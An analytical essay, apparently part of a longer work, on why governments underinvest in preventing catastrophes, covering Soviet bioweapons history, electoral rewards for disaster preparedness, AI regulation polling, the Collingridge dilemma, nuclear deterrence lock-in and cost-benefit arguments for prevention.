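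In the same years Soviet leaders were expanding their own programme. According to CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, they set up an ostensibly civilian organisation, Biopreparat, to run much of it, and a secret project code-named Ferment applied genetic engineering to weapons. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on the programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. A senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989 and described Biopreparat. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had continued in breach of the convention.

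Soviet leaders may have believed that the Americans were cheating too, a belief the United States had encouraged. In their 2012 history of the Soviet programme, Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas describe a covert American campaign of the late 1960s that falsely implied the United States had a secret weapons programme. They call the campaign "a horrendous mistake", according to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists. They also conclude that Soviet officials seem to have increased production of an anthrax weapon because they thought the United States was doing the same, as Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reported.

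Wampler mentions another reason for suspicion: the CIA kept a small stock of biological agents in violation of Nixon's order. But the public learned of this only in 1975, when the Soviet expansion was well under way, so the disclosure probably confirmed Soviet suspicions more than it created them.

At least some of those in charge seem to have sincerely believed that the Americans were cheating. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he had believed in an American programme until December 1991, when he visited American sites and found no sign of one. But this belief cannot explain the whole programme, because the Soviet Union could have relied on its thousands of nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack, as Nixon relied on America's.

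Institutional momentum accounts for much of this gap. The Soviet programme dated from the 1920s, and by the 1970s it supported laboratories, careers and parts of several ministries. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist, persuaded Soviet leaders that the country had fallen behind in genetics and that military research would help it catch up. By Alibek's account, his superiors wanted him to report evidence of American weapons even after he had found none on his visit, which suggests that the programme no longer depended on a real threat. Such momentum can be overcome, however, as it was when Nixon ended the American programme after about 25 years.

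The evidence for aggression is weaker than the size of the programme suggests. Secret weapons cannot intimidate anyone, so these were of little use for bullying other countries in peacetime. The secrecy looks more like greed, since the Soviet Union gained a military option that its rival had given up. In May 1972, a month after signing the convention, the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted missile defences. The United States could check compliance with that treaty fairly well by satellite, and the Soviet Union mostly complied. Keeping that treaty while breaking the convention, which the United States could not check, seems opportunistic but does not necessarily show that the Soviet government was bent on domination.

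This does not rule out aggression, because a government that meant to use the weapons in a war would have hidden them too. The evidence is also incomplete. Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote that outsiders did not know what was happening at three of Russia's military biological facilities. But false beliefs, momentum and opportunism can explain what historians do know, without also assuming a wish to destroy or dominate the United States.

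### Is human nature to blame?

Some writers think that aggression and similar failings have causes more basic than politics. In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that human moral psychology evolved in small groups with simple tools. People care most about those near them and about the near future, and they feel little more for a million victims than for one. Yet technology now allows a few people to kill a great many. Persson and Savulescu doubted that education would change people enough in time, and wanted scientists to look for biomedical ways to improve moral motivation, which they called moral enhancement.

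The philosopher John Harris objected that people who could not choose to do wrong would deserve no credit for doing right. Persson and Savulescu acknowledged a practical difficulty as well, which is that the people who would develop and administer moral enhancement have the same flawed psychology as everyone else. A government that wanted to dominate its neighbours might prefer to make them more peaceful and leave its own soldiers unchanged.

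A theory of human nature also cannot easily explain why some technologies are restrained and others are not. The Globalist's *How States Act (and Feel)* (2025) describes both people and states as emotional, amoral and egoistic, and says that states "tend to weaponize every available tool in their pursuit of dominance". But in 1969 the United States renounced biological weapons it had already developed. Soviet leaders, who had the same human nature, made the opposite decision within a few years. Persson and Savulescu's account fits these cases better because it describes tendencies that institutions can partly restrain, but then much of the explanation comes from the institutions.

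Differences between leaders and situations are a more promising explanation. In E-International Relations, the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow describes how he classified the motives of those who started wars involving great and rising powers since 1648. Of the 107 motives he identified, 62 were standing, meaning rank or prestige, and only 19 were security. If he is right, many leaders fought for something that only one side could have, since a state can rise in rank only if another falls. But his figures depend heavily on judgement, because a leader may seek prestige out of fear, to deter enemies. They also cover only wars, so they leave out cases where a government accepted a lower rank and kept the peace.

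Overconfidence can also look like aggression. In a war game experiment published by Dominic Johnson and colleagues in 2006, people playing the leaders of rival countries were generally overconfident, and those who expected to do best were more likely to launch unprovoked attacks. Latiff (2022), in *Urges to violence*, argues that new weapons encourage this error by making leaders feel invincible. Latiff, a retired American general, recalls helping to write President Reagan's 1986 announcement of a hypersonic aeroplane that was supposedly about three years away. A famous aircraft engineer doubted that anyone could build it in fifty years. Overconfident leaders may have no wish to hurt anyone, and better information might be enough to change their decision.

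### Telling aggression from fear

Proof that a government wanted a war or a weapon does not show that it was aggressive, because it may have been acting out of fear. Glaser makes this point about Germany in 1914. Some historians argue that German leaders deliberately provoked the First World War to expand. Even if they did, anyone who rejects fear as the explanation must also rule out that insecurity made them want to expand.

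The clearest evidence of whether a government is driven by fear or by a desire for dominance is what it does when its rivals make it safer. Britain and France gave Hitler part of Czechoslovakia at Munich in September 1938, and he said he had no further territorial demands in Europe. Six months later he occupied Prague. Fear of Czechoslovakia cannot explain this, because the country had already lost its border defences. The drawback of this test is that rivals have to make a concession first.

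A willingness to pay for a rival's loss is also revealing if the loss brings no safety. In a 2001 laboratory experiment by the economists Daniel Zizzo and Andrew Oswald, participants could destroy each other's winnings at a cost to themselves of up to a quarter of the amount destroyed, and most did. A player who pays a quarter of a point to destroy one point has an a of at least a quarter. But the experimenters had given some players unfair advantages, and the richest lost the most, so resentment of unfairness probably explains part of the result. Governments rarely face this choice, because almost anything that weakens a rival also makes it less dangerous.

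It is dangerous to mistake an aggressive rival for an insecure one, or the reverse. Treating Hitler as merely insecure gave him time and territory. During the Cold War, American hawks thought the Soviet Union was expansionist and wanted more weapons to deter it, while doves thought it was mostly afraid and wanted to reassure it (Glaser, GW Research, 2011). In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union both put several warheads on each missile, which let each country threaten more of the other's missiles in a first strike. Glaser thinks both would have been safer if neither had done this.

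He was fairly optimistic about the United States and China in 2011, because an ocean and nuclear weapons protect each from the other. In his 2024 Foreign Affairs essay he was more pessimistic, at least about Taiwan. China regards the island as part of its territory, so even purely defensive weapons there look threatening to it. Chinese officials call unification a matter of security, while Americans tend to see an attempt to take the island by force as aggression. The two governments disagree about who owns what, and knowing more about each other's motives would not settle that.

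With AI, a government may be able to test a rival's intentions without conceding as much as Britain and France did at Munich. It could propose equal limits that both sides could check, and it would give up nothing unless the rival accepted. A frightened rival would have good reason to accept. A refusal would be harder to interpret, because the rival might want to dominate, distrust the checks, or not think the technology was dangerous.

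## Elections and the weak reward for prevention

A democratic government may neglect a danger even when it fears no rival and no industry is pressuring it, because its leaders face voters long before the danger is likely to arrive. Political short-termism is the tendency of governments to give future costs and benefits less weight than citizens' interests warrant. It has at least three possible causes. Voters may be impatient, which is the usual explanation. They may care about the future but be unable to see whether prevention works, or distrust the politicians who fund it. Or politicians may misjudge voters and neglect prevention that would have won them votes.

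The remedy depends on why elections reward prevention weakly. If voters are impatient, a country may need to protect some decisions from elections. If voters lack evidence or trust, independent audits might help. If politicians misjudge voters, a good opinion poll might be enough.

Most of the research concerns floods, storms and other natural disasters rather than technologies. These disasters happen often enough for researchers to see how voters treat politicians who prepare for them.

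### Disaster spending and presidential votes

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending with votes for president in American counties at the five elections from 1988 to 2004. They divided the spending into relief, which covered payments after a disaster, such as compensation for lost crops, and preparedness, which included flood defences, emergency training and plans for earthquakes. They allowed for national swings and compared each county with itself at other elections, so lasting differences between counties could not explain the results.

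Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief spending. When this spending rose in a county from $1 to $10 per resident over the three years before an election, the party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there, or one extra vote for about every $27,000 of relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote.

Federal spending moved in the direction that these rewards would encourage.

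| Election | Relief per person in the previous three years | Preparedness per person in the previous three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | $5.00 | $1.41 |
| 1992 | $7.20 | $1.00 |
| 1996 | $37.42 | $1.11 |
| 2000 | $34.50 | $1.59 |
| 2004 | $68.18 | $0.53 |

The amounts are in 2008 dollars and leave out firefighting grants, most of which were a response to the terrorist attacks of September 2001. With those grants included, preparedness spending for 2004 was $3.55 per person, still about a twentieth of relief spending.

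Healy and Malhotra also estimated what this neglect cost. When preparedness spending over two election cycles rose by 1%, or about $6.7 million, damage in the next cycle fell by 0.105%, or about $49.4 million. Each dollar prevented $7.37 of damage in that cycle. They assumed that preparations lose 6% of their value each year and that money invested elsewhere would earn 4%, so each four-year cycle's savings are worth about 68% of the previous cycle's. With the first cycle's savings also discounted, each dollar spent saves $5.00 + $3.39 + $2.30 and so on, or about $15 in total.

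This often-repeated figure is uncertain. The standard error implies a 95% range of roughly $3 to $27, though even $3 would be a good return. The figure is also an average, so if governments fund the most urgent projects first, each additional dollar will prevent less damage than the one before.

However, voters rewarded relief only when it went directly to individuals. Relief for shared purposes, such as clearing debris, won no more votes than preparedness did. Voters may therefore have been rewarding money they received personally, whether it came before or after a disaster. Healy and Malhotra could not test this properly, because only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals. The distinction matters here because protection from a global catastrophe is a shared benefit, not a payment to individuals.

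### How impatient are voters?

Healy and Malhotra called voters myopic, but they found little sign of ordinary impatience. Voters did not respond more strongly to spending in the year before an election than to spending over three years, and they did not reward preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term. Impatience would also have to be extreme to explain turning down $7.37 of savings for $1 of spending. Even a voter who ignored everything after the next election cycle would have to discount the future by about 65% a year.

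Other research gives more support to the idea that voters have short memories. *The Electoral Consequences of Natural Disasters* (2025) reports that mayors gained votes from a disaster shortly before an election, which gave them a chance to show leadership, but gained none from a disaster six or nine months before.

In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) measured patience directly in a survey of 2,618 Americans and asked them to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and disaster relief. The most patient respondents gave about $2 million more to preparedness than the least patient, so patience matters only slightly.

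Experience of disasters mattered even less. People who had lived through one, or whose county had suffered heavy damage, did not support preparedness more than anyone else. Bechtel and Mannino suspected that people learn about the danger from a disaster but don't learn that prevention saves more than it costs. They told some respondents that more preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. This raised the amount for preparedness only from $44 million to about $49 million.

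Respondents also paid little attention to price. In another question, average support for a proposed dam that would prevent $20 million of flood damage was about 63 on a 100-point scale when the dam cost $14 million. Cutting the cost to $2 million raised support by less than five points.

In Bechtel and Mannino's study of opposition to preparedness, the median respondent gave preparedness 48% of the money. The federal government was spending about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness. Americans may not have wanted the best possible balance, but they wanted one much closer to it than the government's.

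### A reason to punish careful politicians

Voters who understand all this may still have a reason not to reward prevention. *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) models fully rational voters who are certain that their leaders spend too little on preventing disasters, but who re-elect them anyway and would punish anyone who spent more.

In *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?*, Hartmann (2023) assumes that voters see how much a politician spends on prevention but do not know how likely a disaster was or whether the politician is corrupt. Hartmann also assumes that a corrupt politician will fund unneeded prevention for a chance of private profit.

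A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this discourages honest politicians. Suppose 20 out of every 100 politicians are corrupt and always spend on prevention. The other 80 are honest and spend only when the danger is real, which is 30% of the time, so 24 of them spend. A politician who has spent is then 45% likely to be corrupt (20 out of 44), while an untried challenger is only 20% likely to be. Sensible voters therefore choose the challenger. Honest politicians foresee this and stop spending even when the danger is real, which makes any spending look even more suspicious. Voters would be better off if they could promise to re-elect honest politicians who spend on prevention, but on election day they cannot tell which politicians are honest.

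Voters' efforts to identify competent politicians can create a similar problem. In the model in *To Act or not to Act?* (Fishman and Klunover, 2020), competent politicians know how likely a disaster is, while incompetent ones know only the average likelihood. If voters try to judge competence from a politician's decision, competent politicians ignore what they know, because a choice voters don't expect could lose them the election. Voters get better decisions if they judge only whether the policy turned out well.

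Even these voters can discourage precautions against rare events. Let p be the probability that a disaster will strike without a precaution, and r the probability that voters will find out if the precaution was unnecessary. A politician who does nothing loses office with probability p. One who acts loses office with probability (1 − p)r. Acting is therefore the safer choice for a politician's career when

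p > r / (1 + r).

If voters never find out that a precaution was unnecessary, r is 0 and politicians should take every precaution. But if a catastrophe has a 4% chance of striking during a term, acting benefits politicians only if voters have less than about a 4% chance of discovering that it was unnecessary. Voters may never learn whether a flood barrier was needed, since nobody can be sure what would have happened without it, but they can tell that an unused stockpile of vaccines wasn't needed.

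It is unclear how much distrust holds back prevention. Research reported in UConn Today's *When it Comes to Disaster Prevention Policies, Who Can We Trust?* found that voters are less willing to pay for prevention when policymakers seem to benefit from it. Hartmann's experiment suggests that doubts about whether prevention works may matter more than doubts about honesty. In 2018, 810 people in flood-prone villages in Malawi chose between imaginary candidates. They rewarded effort on relief more than effort on preparedness, even though they knew each candidate's record on corruption. But when they learned that a candidate's preparations had limited the damage, they valued this as much as effective relief. Visiting the disaster site increased a candidate's support more than either did.

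### What voters say they want

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, challenged the idea that voters do not care about prevention. They argued that earlier researchers had inferred voters' opinions from election results without asking them directly. They surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023.

When the 2021 respondents had to choose a priority, 69% chose prevention and 20% chose relief. Majorities of Republicans, Trump voters and people with little trust in government also put prevention first. Before the survey mentioned either, 30% brought up prevention in their own words and 33% brought up relief. Most respondents kept their preference after reading arguments for the other side.

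Gilens and colleagues then asked respondents about an imaginary governor seeking re-election. In some versions, the governor had raised taxes and cut other programmes to spend more on prevention or on relief. In others, the governor had refused to do so. Spending more on prevention raised support 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. The share of respondents who would definitely vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and 1.5 for relief.

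Actual votes offer some support. Gilens and colleagues found 11 state referendums on disaster prevention that legislatures had put on general election ballots since 1990. Voters approved nine, or 82%, compared with 75% of legislature-initiated referendums on all subjects. With so few cases, one more defeat would have put prevention slightly below average. Still, these voters were agreeing to actual spending, up to $6 billion in one case.

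The survey probably overstates how much voters would reward prevention in practice. It defined prevention as spending in advance "to prevent a future disaster", which more or less assumes that the spending works. Hartmann's participants also valued prevention highly when they assumed it worked, but were less impressed by effort alone.

### Popular but unrewarded

Healy and Malhotra's results can still be right, because voters cannot reward something they have not noticed. Everyone in the imaginary election knew what the governor had done, but in a real one, relief would win more votes than prevention if voters were more than 3.3 times as likely to notice it. A gap that large seems plausible, since people remember a cheque that arrived after a flood, while the news rarely covers a levee that holds.

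A 2022 study by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, cited by Gilens and colleagues, found that state legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. Politicians who believe this have little reason to publicise prevention, so voters hear less about it and give less credit for it, which seems to confirm the politicians' belief.

Legislators who neglect prevention may underestimate public support for it but still be right that it won't win them votes. According to Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party*, Short has said that officials should feel "emboldened" to invest more. This is good advice if they can make the investment visible to voters. Otherwise, they may spend the money and gain no votes, like the presidents in Healy and Malhotra's study.

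Project Impact, a federal programme of the late 1990s, suggests that voters may reward prevention more when they can see it. The programme gave communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and residents in preparing for disasters. Between 1996 and 2000 the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9 percentage points better in participating counties than elsewhere, though Healy and Malhotra acknowledge that other differences between the counties could explain this. The Bush administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the day of an earthquake near Seattle. The programme was later credited with limiting the damage.

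A disaster does not reliably make governments prepare for the next one. Healy and Malhotra found that relief spending rose with damage but preparedness spending did not. *Ranking the wrong places* (2026) found no rise in new prevention projects in Italy in the three years after a flood or landslide. The ten provinces with the most prevention funding per head had 6.8% of the later damage, while ten provinces picked at random would have had 12.6%. This poor targeting is hard to blame on national impatience, because the government was already paying for prevention and could have spent the same money where the danger was greater.

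### Pandemics before and after COVID-19

Almost all voters must have noticed COVID-19, so it is a good test of whether a vivid enough disaster can create lasting demand for prevention.

In 2006 California bought three mobile hospitals, 2,400 ventilators and 50 million protective masks in case of a bird flu pandemic. Five years later, with no bird flu pandemic and a large budget deficit, the state stopped paying the $5.8 million a year needed to maintain the hospitals and ventilators, as the Los Angeles Times and the news organisation Reveal reported in March 2020. Voters could see that the state had not needed the equipment, so politicians stood to gain little credit for keeping it. Malhotra argued in Good Authority that America was poorly prepared for COVID-19 largely because voters do not reward politicians for being prepared.

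The COVID-19 pandemic gave politicians more reason to spend on prevention. In Gilens and colleagues' 2021 survey, majorities of even the most sceptical groups, including Trump voters, agreed that the government should have spent more on preparing for a pandemic like COVID-19. In September 2021 the Biden administration proposed spending about $65 billion over seven to ten years on vaccines, tests and other defences against future pandemics, about 1.4% of the $4.6 trillion that Congress had approved for COVID-19 relief. Congress funded little of the plan. It did create a White House office for pandemic preparedness in December 2022, but in 2025 the Trump administration left the office largely unstaffed.

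Fading interest partly explains the weak reward for prevention. Support for more spending on prevention fell by 6.6 points on a 100-point scale between the 2021 and 2023 surveys, about twice as much as support for relief. Interest had faded faster in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina. In late 2006, 30% of residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding, but by mid-2008 only 2% of voters there named flood protection as their main concern.

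Respondents in 2023 still put prevention ahead of relief by a wide margin, for both public health and natural disasters, so voters' opinions cannot explain why Congress did so little. Pandemic policy had become a partisan fight over lockdowns and vaccines, and inflation had made large spending bills unpopular. Every member of Congress could see these pressures, but no organised group was threatening to vote them out over the next pandemic.

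### AI regulation and data centres

Polls show a similar pattern for AI. In a Gallup survey in the spring of 2025, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. Only 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. The Pew Research Center reported in April 2025 that 58% of Americans worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% worried that it would go too far.

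These views seem to have decided few votes in the congressional elections of November 2026, when more voters were concerned about other issues. A candidate can therefore disagree with most voters about AI and lose few votes, especially if AI companies and investors help pay for the campaign. People who support regulation in principle may also disagree about any particular law, and those who want rules on data security may not be thinking about catastrophe.

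Voters were much more decisive about data centres, opposing the industry in nearly all of that month's local ballot measures. This is probably because a data centre's drawbacks are local and easy to see.

The form of the ballot may have mattered as much, because these voters could express a view on data centres without choosing a party or candidate. When California held a separate vote on flood defences in 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina, 64% of voters approved borrowing $4.1 billion. Support reached 67% in Los Angeles County, although most of the money would protect people hundreds of miles away. People will sometimes vote for prevention that mainly helps others if a recent disaster has made the danger vivid and they can vote on the measure directly.

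No American electorate has held a similar vote on the risk of an AI catastrophe. The data-centre measures are a poor substitute because a company that cannot build in one county can build in another, which does not make the AI safer.

### Do autocracies do better?

A ruler who does not have to win elections may be able to plan further ahead. Mancur Olson, the economist behind the theory of collective action, argued that a dictator who expects to stay in power has a reason to invest in the country, because he will collect the benefits. An insecure dictator has no such reason, and may plan even less far ahead than an elected politician.

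Autocracies also have trouble finding out what is going wrong. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no functioning democracy with a free press had suffered a major famine, while China's government let tens of millions of people starve between 1959 and 1961. Local officials had exaggerated their harvests, and nobody could safely contradict them. But Sen also noted that India, which had avoided famine since independence, tolerated widespread chronic malnutrition. Voters and newspapers punished governments more for sudden disasters than for slow ones, so even this advantage of democracy depends partly on how visible the harm is.

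After the SARS outbreak of 2003, China's government built a national system for reporting infectious diseases quickly, a serious investment in prevention that did not depend on voters. But when a new virus appeared in Wuhan in late 2019, local officials played it down, and the police reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about it. The government did not publicly confirm that the virus was spreading between people until 20 January 2020.

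China then kept strict controls for almost three years, longer than most democracies could have. It abandoned them abruptly in December 2022, after protests, when the virus was already spreading and millions of its oldest citizens were not fully vaccinated. The government could impose great hardship on the public for the sake of safety, but it had not used the time to finish vaccinating the elderly, one of the cheapest precautions available.

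## Rare disasters and the problem of acting in time

Pandemics happen often enough for governments to learn from them, even if slowly. A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic that killed billions would be the first of its kind and perhaps the last, so governments would have to prepare for it without having experienced one.

### Losses that teach nothing

*The tragedy of the uncommons* (Wiener, 2016) contrasts very rare catastrophes with the tragedy of the commons. People who share a fishery may overfish it, but they see their catches fall year after year and may eventually agree on quotas. People get no such repeated evidence of a very rare catastrophe. An official who ignores a disaster with a 1% chance of happening each year has a 67% chance of finishing a 40-year career without seeing it, and may well conclude that ignoring it was sensible.

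Wiener blames the neglect of these dangers partly on what he calls the unavailability heuristic. People judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. Yudkowsky (2008) mentions an experiment in which most people guessed that more English words begin with R than have R as their third letter. The reverse is true, but words that begin with R come to mind more easily. Nobody can remember a disaster that has never happened, so nobody has emotional memories of it either. According to Arithmetic of Compassion's *Why Do We Ignore Existential Risks?* (2019), such memories influence people more than statistics do.

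Another cause is that people feel numb to mass death. In a 2007 experiment, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic paid people $5 for a survey and then invited them to donate some of it to fight hunger in Africa. People who read about one seven-year-old girl gave $2.38 on average, while people who read statistics about millions of victims gave $1.14. In a 2019 study, Stefan Schubert and colleagues asked Americans to compare three outcomes: peace, a war that killed 80% of humanity, and a war that killed everyone. Fewer than a quarter thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the war with survivors.

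Wiener also points out that lawsuits are a weak deterrent to catastrophic risks. A company faces about the same legal threat whether it risks destroying a city or a continent, since liability for either would bankrupt it, and after a global catastrophe there might be no courts left to hear the case. Governments can deal with this only by acting in advance, for example by licensing dangerous work or requiring insurance.

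For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy for governments, international bodies, companies and civil society groups. Several said that better safeguards would come only after a sizeable disaster. In early 2020 a United Nations official working on health security said of pandemics that "if a crisis hits tomorrow, it's too late". The sample was small and drawn largely from the researchers' contacts, so the interviews are better evidence of how policymakers see their work than of how often governments wait for a disaster before acting.

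Wiener's main remedy is precaution, but only for dangers that governments cannot learn to manage through experience. He thinks this inability to learn is a better reason for precaution than uncertainty, the usual justification, because a government that is uncertain about a small danger can try a policy and correct it later. He also notes that experts worry more than the public about rare catastrophes, though often less about familiar risks. This suggests giving expert analysis more influence over which catastrophes governments prepare for.

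He warns, though, that a precaution can create another catastrophic risk. Governments could cool the planet by spraying sulphates into the upper atmosphere, for instance, but if a war or a pandemic interrupted the spraying, temperatures could rise very quickly.

### When people fear rare dangers too much

However, in a 1978 study cited by Yudkowsky, people greatly overestimated how often rare causes of death occur. This is compatible with Wiener's account if people have heard about those causes of death. Newspapers, for example, report deaths from tornadoes but seldom report deaths from diabetes.

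The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long argued that vivid risks lead governments to overreact. *Availability cascades*, which he wrote with the economist Timur Kuran in 1999, describes how public alarm can reinforce itself as people hear others express fear, take this as evidence of danger, and express fear too. Politicians and campaigners also have reasons to join in. One of the paper's examples is Alar, a chemical farmers sprayed on apples. After a television programme linked it to cancer in 1989, frightened parents stopped buying apples, although the risk was probably very small.

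Strong emotions can also make people ignore probabilities. In a 2001 study by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, typical participants said they would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. For a painful electric shock, the figures were $7 and $10, so raising the chance from 1% to 99% added only $3.

Overreaction can kill people. After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that the switch caused about 1,600 additional road deaths within a year, roughly six times the number of passengers who died on the hijacked planes.

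Rules made after a frightening accident will probably focus on preventing a repeat of it, though that may not be the greatest danger. Sunstein has defended precautions against irreversible and catastrophic harms, provided that governments also consider what the precautions cost and what new risks they create.

Fear does not always lead to action, either. In surveys during and since the Cold War, many Americans and Russians have said that a nuclear war could well kill them, yet few have named it among their country's biggest problems. The sociologist Howard Schuman and colleagues concluded in 1986 that people saw nuclear war as a distant worry that they could do nothing about. These people could easily imagine the disaster, so difficulty imagining it does not explain their inaction.

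### Too early to know, too late to control

A government that wants to act early may not know what to do. David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, governments could easily control it, but they do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, people have built industries and habits around it, and controlling it is slow and expensive.

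The dilemma is real but often less severe than it sounds. As *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out, a new technology may cause harm in a familiar way. Engineers can estimate the pollution from a new engine before anyone sells it, because they know what its fuel contains. Lead in petrol was likewise a known poison. Politics can also distort how governments treat uncertainty. Fisheries scientists have argued that when nobody knows how many fish can safely be caught, political pressure favours the most optimistic estimate.

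*Social Control of Technological Risks* predicts that three kinds of risk will be the hardest to control: those that arise in newly discovered ways, those that depend heavily on how people respond to a technology, and those that come from broad, loosely defined capabilities. The risks from AI fit at least the last two descriptions.

In *A theory of international technology regulation*, Rabitz (2025) extends the dilemma to relations between states. At first, states disagree about what a technology will do. Only a few have it, and they want to keep its benefits while others want protection from its risks. They therefore agree on little more than declarations and voluntary guidelines. As the technology spreads and its effects become clearer, firmer agreements become possible. But by then industries, ministries and the early guidelines have made it hard to change course, which Rabitz calls lock-in.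 The resulting treaties mostly turn the old guidelines into law.

Synthetic biology, the design or re-engineering of living things, is Rabitz's example of the early stage. The World Health Organization has issued voluntary guidelines on genetically modified mosquitoes, and members of the Biological Weapons Convention have discussed the technology without agreeing on specific rules. The United States has resisted international rules that would burden its companies. Nuclear power illustrates the later stage. Even after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, governments mainly adopted binding versions of existing rules.

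Rabitz's claim that concentration hinders cooperation is compatible with the earlier finding that a few large states have more reason than many small ones to prevent a shared harm, although the two seem to conflict. Two states that would suffer badly from an accident have good reason to make a deal with each other, but less reason to accept rules that mainly protect everyone else. The theory is hard to test because it compares actual treaties with better ones that states might have made, and two cases chosen to illustrate it cannot show how often the pattern occurs.

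### Living with nuclear deterrence

The most dangerous example of lock-in may be nuclear deterrence, in which states threaten nuclear retaliation to deter attacks. According to *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), leaders in the 1940s did not agree that the bomb threatened humanity's survival. President Truman was only half persuaded that it did, and Stalin seems never to have considered international control on those grounds. By the time most leaders recognised the danger, armies, alliances and defence plans depended on the weapons.

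Lock-in persists partly because deterrence seems to work. If it makes major wars rarer but far more destructive, most governments will experience only the benefit. *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?* (Shulman and Thornley, 2024) cites Luisa Rodriguez's average of expert forecasts, which puts the chance of nuclear war between the United States and Russia at 0.38% a year. If that annual chance stayed constant, the cumulative chance would be 1.5% over a four-year presidential term, 26% over an 80-year life and 85% over five centuries. Every president could reasonably expect to leave office before a war happened, and successive generations could keep postponing the problem for the same reason.

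This doesn't prove that keeping nuclear weapons is a regulatory failure. Deterrence may have prevented a third world war fought with conventional weapons, and a state that disarmed might face a rival that had secretly kept some bombs. People deciding together today might accept a 0.38% annual risk if they thought the alternatives were worse. Their descendants might choose differently, because they would inherit the risk without having enjoyed the earlier decades of peace. Lock-in is also not absolute. The world's nuclear stockpile has fallen by more than 80% since 1986, although the remaining weapons could still kill a large part of humanity.

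### Generations that gamble

Pitsuwan (2022), in *Intergenerational experimentation and catastrophic risk*, models how successive generations might treat a technology whose safety is unknown.

1. Each generation lives for two periods, first as the young and then as the old.
2. The young decide whether to use the technology. Using it brings them a benefit, s.
3. The technology may be safe. If it is dangerous, each use has a probability λ of causing a catastrophe, which costs everyone alive 1.
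4. The old gain nothing when the young use the technology, but they suffer from any catastrophe.
5. Each use without a catastrophe makes everyone more confident that the technology is safe.

Let p be the probability that the technology is dangerous. A young generation that thought only about the present would use it as long as its own expected loss, pλ, was no more than s, so its cut-off would be p = s/λ. Counting the equal loss to the old as well would halve the cut-off.

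Thinking ahead can make the young either more careful or more reckless. If they use the technology safely, the next generation will be more willing to use it and may cause a catastrophe when they are old. But if they expect the next generation to use it anyway, they may take the benefit while they can. The model therefore has a range of equilibria. If s is 0.1 and λ is 20%, Pitsuwan's formulas give the following cut-offs, where the best one is that of a planner who adds up the welfare of all generations.

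| Weight on the next period | How long the damage lasts | Generations' cut-off for p | Best cut-off for p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | One period | 44% to 56% | 29% |
| 0.9 | One period | 44% to 61% | 48% |
| 0.98 | One period | 44% to 62% | 78% |
| 0.9 | Forever | 22% to 29% | 7% |

When the damage is temporary, selfish generations can be too reckless or too cautious. A very patient planner would take more risk than they do, because if the technology turns out to be safe, all later generations benefit from knowing that. When the damage is permanent, the planner would take less risk than they do. In the example, the generations then accept a probability of danger three to four times as high as the planner would.

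The model also shows that a quiet period is weak evidence against the risk of a rare disaster. Suppose people are initially 40% sure that a technology is dangerous. If a dangerous version would cause a catastrophe in 20% of uses, ten uses without one should lower their estimate to 7%. If it would cause a catastrophe in only 1% of uses, they should still be 38% sure. A society that treats ten quiet uses as proof of safety in both cases makes the mistake Wiener describes.

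Permanent damage in this model harms every later generation, whereas extinction would prevent those generations from being born. How much a planner should fear extinction therefore depends partly on whether people who would never be born count as victims, which is a separate moral question.

### What living people would pay for

In *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture published by the Australian Treasury, the economist and politician Andrew Leigh called extinction "the ultimate market failure" because most of the people with a stake in preventing it have not been born. They cannot vote, buy insurance or sue. But Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should do much more to prevent it even if future generations do not matter.

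They use ordinary cost-benefit analysis, as American agencies do for road safety. Their programme would develop vaccines and protective equipment, monitor wastewater for new pathogens, fund AI safety research and reduce the risk of nuclear war. It would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, and they assume it would reduce the chance of a catastrophe killing at least five billion people in that decade by 0.1 percentage points.

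1. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five people in every nine, so the programme would reduce each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million per life, the lowest value used by the Department of Transportation, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting this by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion.

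About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans who were alive in 2025. The programme therefore passes the test without counting foreigners or anyone not yet born.

If this is right, numbness to mass death and the weak electoral reward for prevention are better candidates for explaining why governments spend so little. Neglect of future generations is not needed to explain it, and neither is free riding between countries, because the United States would gain more than it spent even if no other country contributed.

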